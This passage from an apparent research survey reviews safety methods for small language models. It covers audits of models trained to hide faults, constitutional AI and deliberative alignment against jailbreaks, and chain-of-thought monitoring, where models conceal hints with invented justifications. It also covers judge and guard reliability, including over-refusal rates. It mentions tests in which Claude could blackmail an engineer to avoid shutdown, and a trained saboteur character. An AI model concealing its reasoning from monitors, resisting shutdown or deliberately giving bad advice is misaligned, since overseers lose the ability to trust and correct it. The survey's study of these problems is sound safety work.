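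The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. The table shows the results for some of the tools, averaged over all the models.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations where the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
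| Many prompts with the start of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Ready-made transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only require control over the model's input text, so anyone who runs an open-weight copy can use them. They worked because a second language model wrote many different prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the auditor never used it.

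Tools that read or changed a model's internal states helped the auditor on only some models. The improvement was clearest for document-trained models given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The auditor's average success rate on these models rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger kind, which also penalised confessions, these tools made the auditor slightly worse on average. Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to interpret, while others misled it. For example, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

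As in the smaller models, the training method had a large effect. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations and given the stronger kind. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match the strength of the behaviours, so some of the gap may come from differences in how often the models showed them. An ordinary deployed model with an accidental fault hasn't been trained to avoid confessing it, so varied prompting may work better on such models than it did on the hardest ones here.

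## Do methods that rely on the model's own judgement work on weak models?

Some safety methods rely partly on the model's own judgement, unlike auditing, where the auditor does the judging. Developers ask the model to criticise its own answers, to reason about a safety policy before answering, or to write out its reasoning so that somebody else can check it. A team that uses such a method on a small or poorly trained model is therefore relying on that model to tell good answers from bad ones.

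### Constitutional AI step by step

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022 to make a model less harmful with very few human labels. People write a short list of principles, called the constitution, and models do most of the remaining work:

1. The model answers a set of harmful or provocative requests.
2. The software picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its answer in the light of it.
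3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the requests paired with the rewritten answers.
5. The fine-tuned model answers each request twice, a model picks the answer that better fits a principle, and the developer trains on these preferences.

For the last step, Anthropic trained a separate reward model on the preferences and then used reinforcement learning. Small teams often use DPO instead, which needs no reward model. If *a* is the preferred answer and *b* the rejected one, DPO minimises

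*loss = −log S( β · [ log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b)) ] )*

Here *p* is an answer's probability under the model in training, *p₀* is its probability under the starting model, and *S* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose training doubles the probability of *a* and halves that of *b*. The bracket is then log 4, or 1.39, and with *β* at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The formula has no term for whether *a* is actually the better answer, so training also reinforces the judge's mistakes.

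The revision step has a similar weakness. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states formally that the method succeeds only if the revised answer is better aligned than the first.

### A replication on Llama 3 8B

Anthropic's original model had about 52 billion parameters. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3 8B. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, then trained it on 10,000 revised conversations and about 5,000 preference pairs. The table compares the final model with the version that had only learned to follow instructions. MT-Bench gives two-turn conversations a score out of 10.

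| Measure | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HEx-PHI | 71% | 42% | −41% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 | −3% |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 | −19% |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 | −10% |

Zhang reports that harmlessness improved by 40 per cent and helpfulness fell by 9 per cent, but these are relative changes on two different tests. Nearly all the loss of helpfulness came in the second turn. The model still complied with 42 per cent of the harmful requests. In the DataShield experiments, Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 7.9 per cent on the same benchmark, although the two studies used different judges.

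The final model also showed signs of collapse, meaning that training on generated text had degraded its output. It would end an answer by offering further help, wishing the user a great day and adding a smiley, then repeat the same lines over and over. Zhang traced this to the revised answers, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate.

Zhang concludes that self-improvement, like mathematical reasoning, emerges only in larger models. The experiment can't establish that, because Zhang did not train a larger model in the same way on the same flawed data. Repeated emojis are also easy to filter out, and they are weak evidence of whether the model can recognise harm.

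The replication doesn't isolate the model's own judgement either, because GPT-4o, a much stronger model, chose the preferred answers. Zhang doesn't report results after the revision stage alone, so the model's self-criticism may have contributed most of the improvement or very little.

In one of Zhang's examples, a user asked which bank robbers had been most effective. One answer was a refusal on the grounds that the question would need "an immense amount of research", and the other was an explanation that bank robbery is a serious crime. GPT-4o, the judge, chose the first, although its excuse was plainly untrue. The judging principle covered only toxicity and bias, so honesty was not a criterion.

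A different task gives better evidence that self-improvement depends on size. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), models inspected their own weights, tried out edits and kept those that passed their own tests. A model with 27 billion parameters raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 new problems. The 4B and 9B models made edits that broke them, and the 2B model made no edit. Editing weights is much harder than rewriting a paragraph, so smaller models may still be capable of self-criticism.

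### Self-critique without training

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only the first three steps of Constitutional AI, with no training. Each model answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The four models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were abliterated (modified to suppress refusals) so that existing refusal habits wouldn't hide the effect of self-critique.

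The two Llama-based models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek's reasoning model distilled into the same base, improved most. The DeepSeek model produced no harmful revised answers in several of the six categories, though each category had only 15 requests. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B often failed to identify the harm, and some of their critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 8B usually identified the problem but sometimes only added a warning and left the harmful content.

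General ability doesn't explain this ranking. The two better critics had the lowest MMLU scores, 55.7 per cent for the DeepSeek model and 68.3 for Llama, compared with 72.3 for Gemma and 74.2 for Qwen. The DeepSeek model reasons before it answers, which may have helped.

Abliteration is another likely cause, because it damaged Qwen more than the other two models. Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7 to 53.7 per cent, close to guessing, while the Llama-based models lost less than a point. The abliterated Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, yet it could still pick out harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. It had kept much of its knowledge about harm but no longer applied it when asked directly. An ordinary copy of Qwen might criticise itself much better, but this experiment can't show that.

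### What could a small developer copy from Anthropic?

Self-revision works in much stronger models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced harmful actions in its Claude models. The tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action after training on different data, averaged over three such tests.

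| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, conduct with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, conduct with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The small advice dataset is the most interesting for other developers. Claude drafted questions from users in ethically difficult situations, improved them, and answered them with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution. It then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this last step, the rate of harmful actions was 19 per cent, so nearly all the benefit depended on the rewriting. When they left out the step of improving the questions, the rate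 rose only to 2 per cent.

The last step is essentially the revision step of constitutional AI, and Claude Sonnet 4 performed it on its own training data. A model with 8 billion parameters may not revise its answers well enough to get the same benefit.

A small developer can copy several of the other ingredients. Anyone can write principles. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports, for example, that the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its open model Apertus with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values. A dataset of 3 million tokens is small enough for a LoRA run on one graphics card, and a stronger open-weight model could do the rewriting.

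Other parts are harder to reproduce. Anthropic also trained on invented documents about its constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, which cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. This came before chat training, so a small developer would need the base model and would have to repeat the chat training. Anthropic's varied reinforcement learning environments are even harder to reproduce. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Sonnet- and Haiku-class Claude models and warn that other organisations' base models may respond differently.

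The closest open equivalent is *Open Character Training* by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on eleven characters, each defined by about ten sentences such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, wrote the preferred answers for DPO while playing the character, and the small model's ordinary answers were the rejected ones.

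The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself as further training data. The conversations were much more varied than the reflections, and including them made collapse less severe. The finished models did about as well on general benchmarks as before. Small models can therefore learn from their own text without severe collapse if a stronger model has taught them first and the text is varied enough.

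Maiya and colleagues mostly tested whether the characters were consistent and hard to dislodge, rather than whether the models refused harmful requests. One of the eleven characters, trained with the same method, was a saboteur who gives bad advice on purpose. The method makes a small model follow a written character, so the model's safety depends on the character the developer writes.

### Teaching small models to reason about a safety policy

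Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Small models usually learn this from a stronger teacher. The teacher receives a harmful request with the relevant policy, and writes its reasoning and a refusal. A guard model discards harmful answers. The developer then removes the policy text and fine-tunes the small model on the request, reasoning and answer, so the small model has to reason without seeing the policy.

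In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this with refusal training, which uses the same requests and final answers but no reasoning. They also tested their own variant, EASE, which adds a second round of training that teaches the student to reason only about the kinds of disguised request that had previously fooled it and to answer everything else directly. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, for two sets of disguised harmful requests, and the average length of answers to ordinary common-sense questions.

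| Model and training | WildJailbreak | DAN | Tokens per ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 1.5B** | | | |
| As released | 42.8 | 8.4 | 29 |
| Refusal training | 23.3 | 6.1 | 30 |
| Reasoning about every request | 11.7 | 2.2 | 317 |
| EASE | 6.9 | 3.5 | 31 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | | | |
| As released | 32.5 | 12.2 | 27 |
| Refusal training | 12.7 | 9.4 | 29 |
| Reasoning about every request | 11.1 | 5.6 | 340 |
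| EASE | 3.4 | 4.4 | 33 |

Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters benefited from learning to reason about safety, and its scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Reasoning about every request made ordinary answers about ten times as long, which matters on a phone or an old laptop. EASE avoided nearly all of the added length.

EASE's advantage on WildJailbreak is partly due to its second round of training, which used examples from the same collection. On DAN, which was not used in training, EASE did slightly worse than full reasoning in the 1.5B model. The same guard model both filtered the training data and judged the results. The general tests contained few harmless requests that sound harmful, so they can't show whether the students refuse too much.

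*Deliberative Alignment Is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) found that the benefit varied more across six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Two of the students were attacked with PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording a harmful request. Safety reasoning cut the attack's success rate from 68 to 18 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 88 to 68 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, since the two models came from different families and had different teachers.

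Studies disagree about which teacher to use. Shi and colleagues tested one student with 250 requests. A 14B teacher worked better than larger ones, perhaps because a small student can't follow very sophisticated reasoning, and a 7B teacher was too weak. Pathmanathan and Huang tried seven teachers on all six students and found no simple relation between the teacher's size and the student's safety. Both teams found that weak teachers do harm. A 14B student lost about half of its general performance after learning from a 1.5B teacher.

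Students also kept unsafe habits from before the training. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request and found that, for many requests where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers tended to resemble what the student would have done before it learned to reason. For each answer, they compared the internal state at the last token in the trained student, *h₁*, with the state in the untrained student, *h₀*:

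*similarity = (h₁ · h₀) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₀‖)*

Choosing the answer with the lowest similarity cut successful attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on three benchmarks, but made almost no difference against PAIR. It also requires generating eight answers to every request and keeping a second model in memory. An operator who chose a small model to save money would probably do better to spend the budget on better training data.

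### Does a small model's answer depend on its written reasoning?

Written reasoning also lets a monitor, either a person or another model, check the steps for signs of bad intent or a hidden influence. This helps only if the steps have something to do with the answer.

In the best-known early study of whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short, corrupted or reworded that reasoning. On many tasks, larger models' answers depended on it less, which suggested that their reasoning was less faithful. Bentham and colleagues replied in 2024 that the measure was closely tied to accuracy. After they corrected for models' preferences for particular answer letters, small models' reasoning looked much more faithful.

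*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) avoided part of this problem with a puzzle in which every step has one right answer. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model writes down their contents after each swap. Suppose the first swap gives B, A, C, D. Xin replaces this line with C, A, B, D and lets the model continue. If the next swap is of boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the written line will write C, A, D, B, while one that has tracked the boxes internally will write B, A, D, C. The table shows results for some of the 25 models, in per cent.

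| Model | Own steps correct | Followed the altered step | Followed it, own steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 23 | 18 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40 | 27 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3 4B, 4-bit | 88 | 87 | 88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96 | 91 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

On this puzzle, the written steps determined the answers of larger models much more reliably than those of smaller ones. After the change, the smallest models mostly lost track and wrote something else that was wrong. They rarely returned to the correct sequence, so they weren't working out the answer separately from the written steps. Quantising Qwen3 4B to 4 bits made it slightly less accurate and slightly less dependent on its steps.

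The early finding and this one can both be right. With four or more swaps, no model that could do the puzzle well did better than chance without written steps, so these models had to use the steps. With only two swaps, the 0.6B chat version of Qwen3 solved 9 per cent of puzzles without writing anything, and the 14B version solved 58 per cent. A larger model can solve more tasks without written steps, and on those tasks its written reasoning may have no effect on its answer. Xin tested one kind of puzzle and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to long reasoning about ordinary problems.

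### Does the reasoning admit what changed the answer?

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still leave out something that influenced it. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how often twelve open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, acknowledged in their reasoning a hint that had changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. The number of parameters active for each token explained only 7 per cent of this variation. QwQ and OLMo 3.1, which both have 32 billion parameters, acknowledged the hint in 56.3 and 81.0 per cent of these cases respectively.

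With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the smallest model, OLMo 3 7B, scored 56.9 per cent, well below the 32B model from the same developer. But when Young used keyword matching backed by three other judges, the 7B model scored 80.2 per cent and the 32B model 71.9. Over all twelve models, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports average rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent for three ways of labelling the same cases. Differences this large between judges make it impossible to tell from these data whether smaller models are less open about hints.

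The choice of which text to monitor matters more. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An operator who discards the reasoning to save storage loses most of this evidence.

The training method also affects how much a model's reasoning reveals. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs Remain Monitorable When Being Unfaithful Requires Computation*, followed OLMo 3 32B through its training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model took hints most often but was also most open about it, even describing how it found the right answer and then gave in to the hint. After DPO, it took fewer hints but more often concealed them by inventing a justification for the suggested answer. The final reinforcement learning stage didn't restore the earlier openness. This is one model family, but it shows that further training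 can improve a model's behaviour while making its reasoning less informative about that behaviour.

Much less is known about distilled models, and Young lists none among the twelve. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on reasoning written by a 7B DeepSeek model, then compared which sentences of a reasoning text each model paid most attention to. The overlap in their top five sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.41 on one measure and from 0.23 to 0.31 on another, where 1 is complete agreement. This suggests the student picked up a little of how its teacher uses reasoning. The experiment didn't test whether it also picks up the teacher's openness about hints.

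### When weakness helps the overseer

A weak model is less able to hide what it is doing. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model that can't do a calculation internally has to write it out, where a monitor can see it. They tested this only on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on eleven models from six families, using simple hints that stated a wrong answer and complex hints that the model had to decode by arithmetic.

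All eleven models took simple hints more often than chance would explain, and they often concealed it. GPT-5.5's rate of concealed hint-taking was 38 percentage points above the rate at which it chose the same wrong answer without a hint. With complex hints, concealed hint-taking fell close to the no-hint rate in most models, and GPT-5.5 was 5 points above it. Some models may have failed to decode the complex hints or declined to use them, and the test can't distinguish either case from models having to reveal that they used the hint.

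Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed to write:

*necessity = accuracy with written reasoning − accuracy without it*

For hints hidden in long multiplications, this was at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8 but 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5, and most of the other models also needed to write out the working. Most models could solve the logic puzzles without writing out the working, but gpt-oss-120b needed to write it out, as did OLMo 3 32B on the harder puzzles. Tasks that expose a weaker model's reasoning may therefore not expose a stronger model's, because the stronger model can solve them without writing. *MonitorBench*, a 2026 benchmark that Xin discusses, also found that more capable models tend to be harder to monitor.

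But none of the eleven models is small by the standards of this report, and Xin's results suggest that the advantage disappears in very weak models. Models with about 1 billion parameters often lost track partway through the puzzle, so their earlier steps were a poor guide to the final answer. A monitor probably works best on a model that is good enough to use its written reasoning but still needs it, and which models fit that description depends on the task.

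Models usually mentioned the hints even when they could have decoded them silently, so necessity doesn't fully explain why they did. Dhoot and colleagues suspect it is a habit from training. Further fine-tuning could weaken such a habit without making the model more capable. Many harmful requests, such as one for an insulting message, also need no calculation, so a model's weakness doesn't help the overseer with them.

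A monitor may fail to catch a fault even when the model's reasoning is readable. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-weight reasoning models on security flaws in code. The models' internal states contained relevant information that influenced their answers, yet a monitor that had the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common label. In tests with hints from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the internal states failed to isolate a compact cause.

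An operator can check part of this without special tools. They can run the same real tasks with and without written reasoning to measure the model's necessity score, then plant a few hints and see how often the reasoning mentions them. The operator needs to repeat both checks after fine-tuning or quantisation, since either can change how the model uses its written reasoning.

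## How far can judges, guard models and safety scores be trusted on poor models?

Most figures for harmful compliance come from a judge, and researchers mainly check judges against human labels on standard sets of answers. A poor copy may ramble, stop early or reply with a single letter. A judge's mistakes on such text can make the copy look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### How a safety score is produced

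An evaluator sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests, formatted in its chat template, and a judge labels the answers. The evaluator also sets a maximum answer length and a "temperature", which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, while at 0.7 it may answer the same request differently each time.

Different judges can give broken output opposite labels. Suppose a model answers a request for a bomb recipe with "the the the". A keyword search finds no refusal phrase and counts the answer as compliance, whereas a judge looking for harmful content should find none and count it as safe. If the model wrote nothing else, its harmful compliance score could therefore be 100 per cent or zero, depending on the judge. A judge that has to choose between "refused" and "complied" may well label gibberish a refusal. A missing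 or wrong chat template can cause the same problem.

A length limit can hide harm that comes late in an answer, and it may affect two versions of a model differently. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) capped answers at 256 tokens. On one benchmark, 35.5 per cent of the original model's Korean answers reached the cap, compared with at most 6.5 per cent for its fine-tuned copies. The cap could have made the original look safer than it was, so they generated the answers again with a higher limit, and the result stayed the same.

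The researchers in that study also chose the threshold for failure. The guard model labels answers safe, controversial or unsafe, and they counted controversial answers as failures along with unsafe ones.

### When the judge's errors change with the model

Let *π* be the true share of refusals, *s* the share of refusals that the judge recognises, and *c* the share of other answers that it labels correctly. The measured refusal rate is

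*m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)*

Suppose an original model and its copy both refuse 80 per cent of requests, and *c* is 0.95 for both. The judge recognises 90 per cent of the original's refusals but only 70 per cent of the copy's, because the copy words them differently. The measured refusal rates are 73 and 57 per cent, so the copy's rate appears to be 16 percentage points lower although the true rates are equal. If *s* and *c* were the same for both models, a judge that does better than chance could understate a difference but couldn't create or reverse one.

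*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) looked for such errors in eight models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, at 16 bits and in the 4-bit NF4 format. Two people labelled 100 answers, 90 of them to harmful requests. The table shows how several judges did on those 90 answers. The rows for Llama Guard and WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, cover only 86 of them.

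| Judge | Looks for | Share found | Share of its labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, first version | refusal | 33% | 68% |
| Keyword search, corrected | refusal | 80% | 80% |
| WildGuard | refusal | 95% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | harm | 56% | 50% |
| WildGuard | harm | 81% | 79% |

The first keyword search checked only the first 200 characters of each answer, so it missed refusals that followed a long preamble. It also missed every "can't" that one model family wrote with a curly apostrophe. The sample deliberately included 20 answers that exposed these two faults, and the search found 60 per cent of the refusals in the rest of the sample. Xu and colleagues had to correct for a similar problem in Yi-1.5 9B, which sometimes put stray spaces inside its refusal phrases.

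Refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits, according to the corrected keyword search. After Abbas and colleagues adjusted for the human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. Some of the apparent damage was therefore judge error, and some came from answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. These estimates rest on few labelled answers, and the two people who labelled them often disagreed before settling on final labels.

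Other research suggests that this problem extends beyond keyword searches. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the answers, and that smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge. That study used only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so its low accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary tests.

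Giving the judge better instructions may not help much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from their own.

### Repeating the same fine-tune

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a study from Canada's National Research Council, measured how much a safety score moves when nothing important changes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. Including those from a later experiment, 150 copies answered 440 harmful requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

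In the most extreme case, Llama copies fine-tuned for four passes through the Dolly dataset complied with 73 to 82 per cent of the requests, depending only on the random seed. Scores also varied across five runs of the test on the same copy, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one Llama copy scolded the user in one run and wrote racist remarks in another.

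A higher temperature raised average harmful compliance in the Llama copies but made no clear difference in the Mistral ones. The ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with a single Llama copy could have concluded the opposite. But fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca raised harmful compliance substantially in every case. The randomness therefore matters more when comparing two defences that differ by a few points than when testing whether fine-tuning does damage at all.

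The size of that damage is less certain. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the base versions, which had much less safety training to lose. If they used the base versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer requests at all.

### Did the fine-tuned model learn its task?

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same institution, checked whether fine-tuned models could perform the task they were trained for. The researchers fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca and on four tasks with checkable answers, using four LoRA settings and five passes. Each copy then answered 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks.

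The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 8B labelled harmful, for the copy that did best at each task. The tasks are mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC), and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ).

| Model | Before | GSM8K | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
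| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The high ARC figures for Qwen are probably mostly a judging error rather than a collapse of safety. ARC trains a model to reply with one letter, and some copies then answered harmful requests with one letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe. BoolQ also trains very short answers, so its low figure of 5.2 isn't good evidence of safety. Task accuracy didn't reveal the problem, since the Qwen3 4B copy answered 87 per cent of ARC questions correctly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers to the safety requests, because incoherent text tends to have high perplexity. Reading twenty of the answers would also have shown what was wrong.

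The choice of test also changed the conclusions. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests from BeaverTails. As Llama 3.2 1B was trained on Alpaca, harm fell according to Llama Guard, but compliance rose according to a judge of refusals. This difference between measures may explain why the two Canadian studies disagree about longer training. Fraser and colleagues judged refusal and found that harmful compliance rose or stayed level with more passes through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly judged harm and found that it generally fell after the first two passes.

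A defence can also look safe because it stops the model from learning. SafeLoRA compares the original chat model with its base version and adjusts LoRA updates that don't fit the difference between the two models. The table shows its effect on Llama 3.1 8B trained on GSM8K.

| Version | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Plain LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest copy | 49.7% | 2.5% |
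| SafeLoRA, most accurate copy | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest copy had lost most of what the model had learned, while the most accurate copy was nearly as safe and had lost almost none of it. A fair test should therefore compare defences on copies that have learned the task about equally well.

### What people found when they read the answers

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested whether a rise in harm measured by a guard model is real. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, using three seeds. They then used Qwen3Guard to label the answers to 291 harmful requests in each language.

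The share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 per cent, while the English share hardly changed. The Korean share rose just as much when the training data contained no Korean, so an operator who tests only the languages in the training data can miss the increase.

Four people then read Korean answers from the original and from one fine-tuned copy without being told which model had written each. The guard model had measured a 14.1-point rise in unsafe answers for this copy. Three native speakers from outside the team also found the copy less safe, but by 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, or about 40 to 75 per cent of the guard's figure. The fourth reader, one of the researchers, counted more unsafe answers from the copy too, but the difference could have been chance.

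The guard seems to have flagged answers partly because of how the fine-tuned copies wrote, since the share of their Korean answers to harmless requests that it flagged also rose by 5.5 points. If this effect inflated the figure for harmful requests by the same amount, the average rise across the three seeds would shrink from 12.7 to 7.2 points. This correction is rough because the harmless requests were written to sound dangerous and nobody read the answers to them.

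Three other guards matched the researchers' own labels on only 18 to 22 of 30 Korean answers, compared with 24 for Qwen3Guard, so switching to one of them wouldn't have solved the problem. On a second model, Granite 4.1 3B, the guard measured a rise from 19.2 to 40.3 per cent. Two readers confirmed a rise and two did not, so the Korean result may not hold equally well for other models.

### Scoring excessive refusal as well

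A model that refuses everything scores well if only harmful compliance is measured. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) therefore also measures excessive refusal in 21 open-weight models. The table shows results for four of them on OR-Bench, whose requests sound risky but are mostly harmless.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
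| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

How often models refused harmless requests was almost unrelated to how often they carried out harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.03 across the models. Airavata, an Indian model, refused far more harmless requests than Llama 3 but also carried out far more harmful ones. An operator therefore can't tell from a high refusal rate that a model refuses the right requests.

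Two judges from different model families ranked the models almost identically on excessive refusal (correlation 0.99) but agreed far less on harmful compliance (0.36). They disagreed most on answers that gave some help along with a disclaimer. Many models also had harmful compliance close to zero, which left little difference between them for the judges to rank.

Al Hasan and Biswas report that a human check of 50 disagreements between two judges supported one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. These figures can't both be right, since a person can agree with at most one of two conflicting labels. The check therefore doesn't show which judge to trust.

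### Guard models as safeguards

An operator can also use a guard to block harmful requests or answers while the system runs. This suits poor models because a guard reads only text and doesn't depend on the main model's internal states. Bad fine-tuning or compression of the main model doesn't change the requests a guard screens, but it can make the answers odd, so all the judging errors above apply to a guard that screens answers.

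On standard test sets, the best guards perform about equally well. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports F1 scores between 82.8 and 84.9 out of 100 for four of them. F1 combines the share of harmful text a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Guards with similar overall scores can still make very different errors. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards as moderators and found one that flagged 85 per cent of harmless content and another that missed 54 per cent of harmful content.

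False alarms matter more in a running service than in a safety test, because most requests to a service are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a guard catches 80 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It blocks 80 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones. In the Korean tests, the guard flagged 5.6 per cent of the original model's answers to harmless requests and about 11 per cent of the fine-tuned copies' answers. Those requests looked more suspicious than most, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms, but fine-tuning could still increase them considerably.

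Guard models also need memory. WildGuard, the best judge in Abbas and colleagues' tests, is several times larger than any of the models it judged. Llama Guard 3 1B is small enough for many devices but missed 44 per cent of the harmful answers. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) proposes a lightweight guard that runs on the user's device and is designed for quantised small models.

Compressing a guard doesn't necessarily make it worse. Meta reduced Llama Guard 3 1B to about 440 megabytes, a seventh of its size, by removing parts of the network, storing the weights at 4 bits and retraining it on the outputs of a larger guard. According to *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), the compressed version had a better F1 score and fewer false alarms than the original in English and in five of eight other languages. This result only covers compression with retraining, and a plain 4-bit conversion might do worse. Fine-tuning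 a guard poses a separate risk, which *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studied by training three guards on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can easily run it without a guard, but a company that hosts a model can screen every request. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its harmful compliance fell instead of rising. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during training or when the model answers, but an outsider can't tell which.

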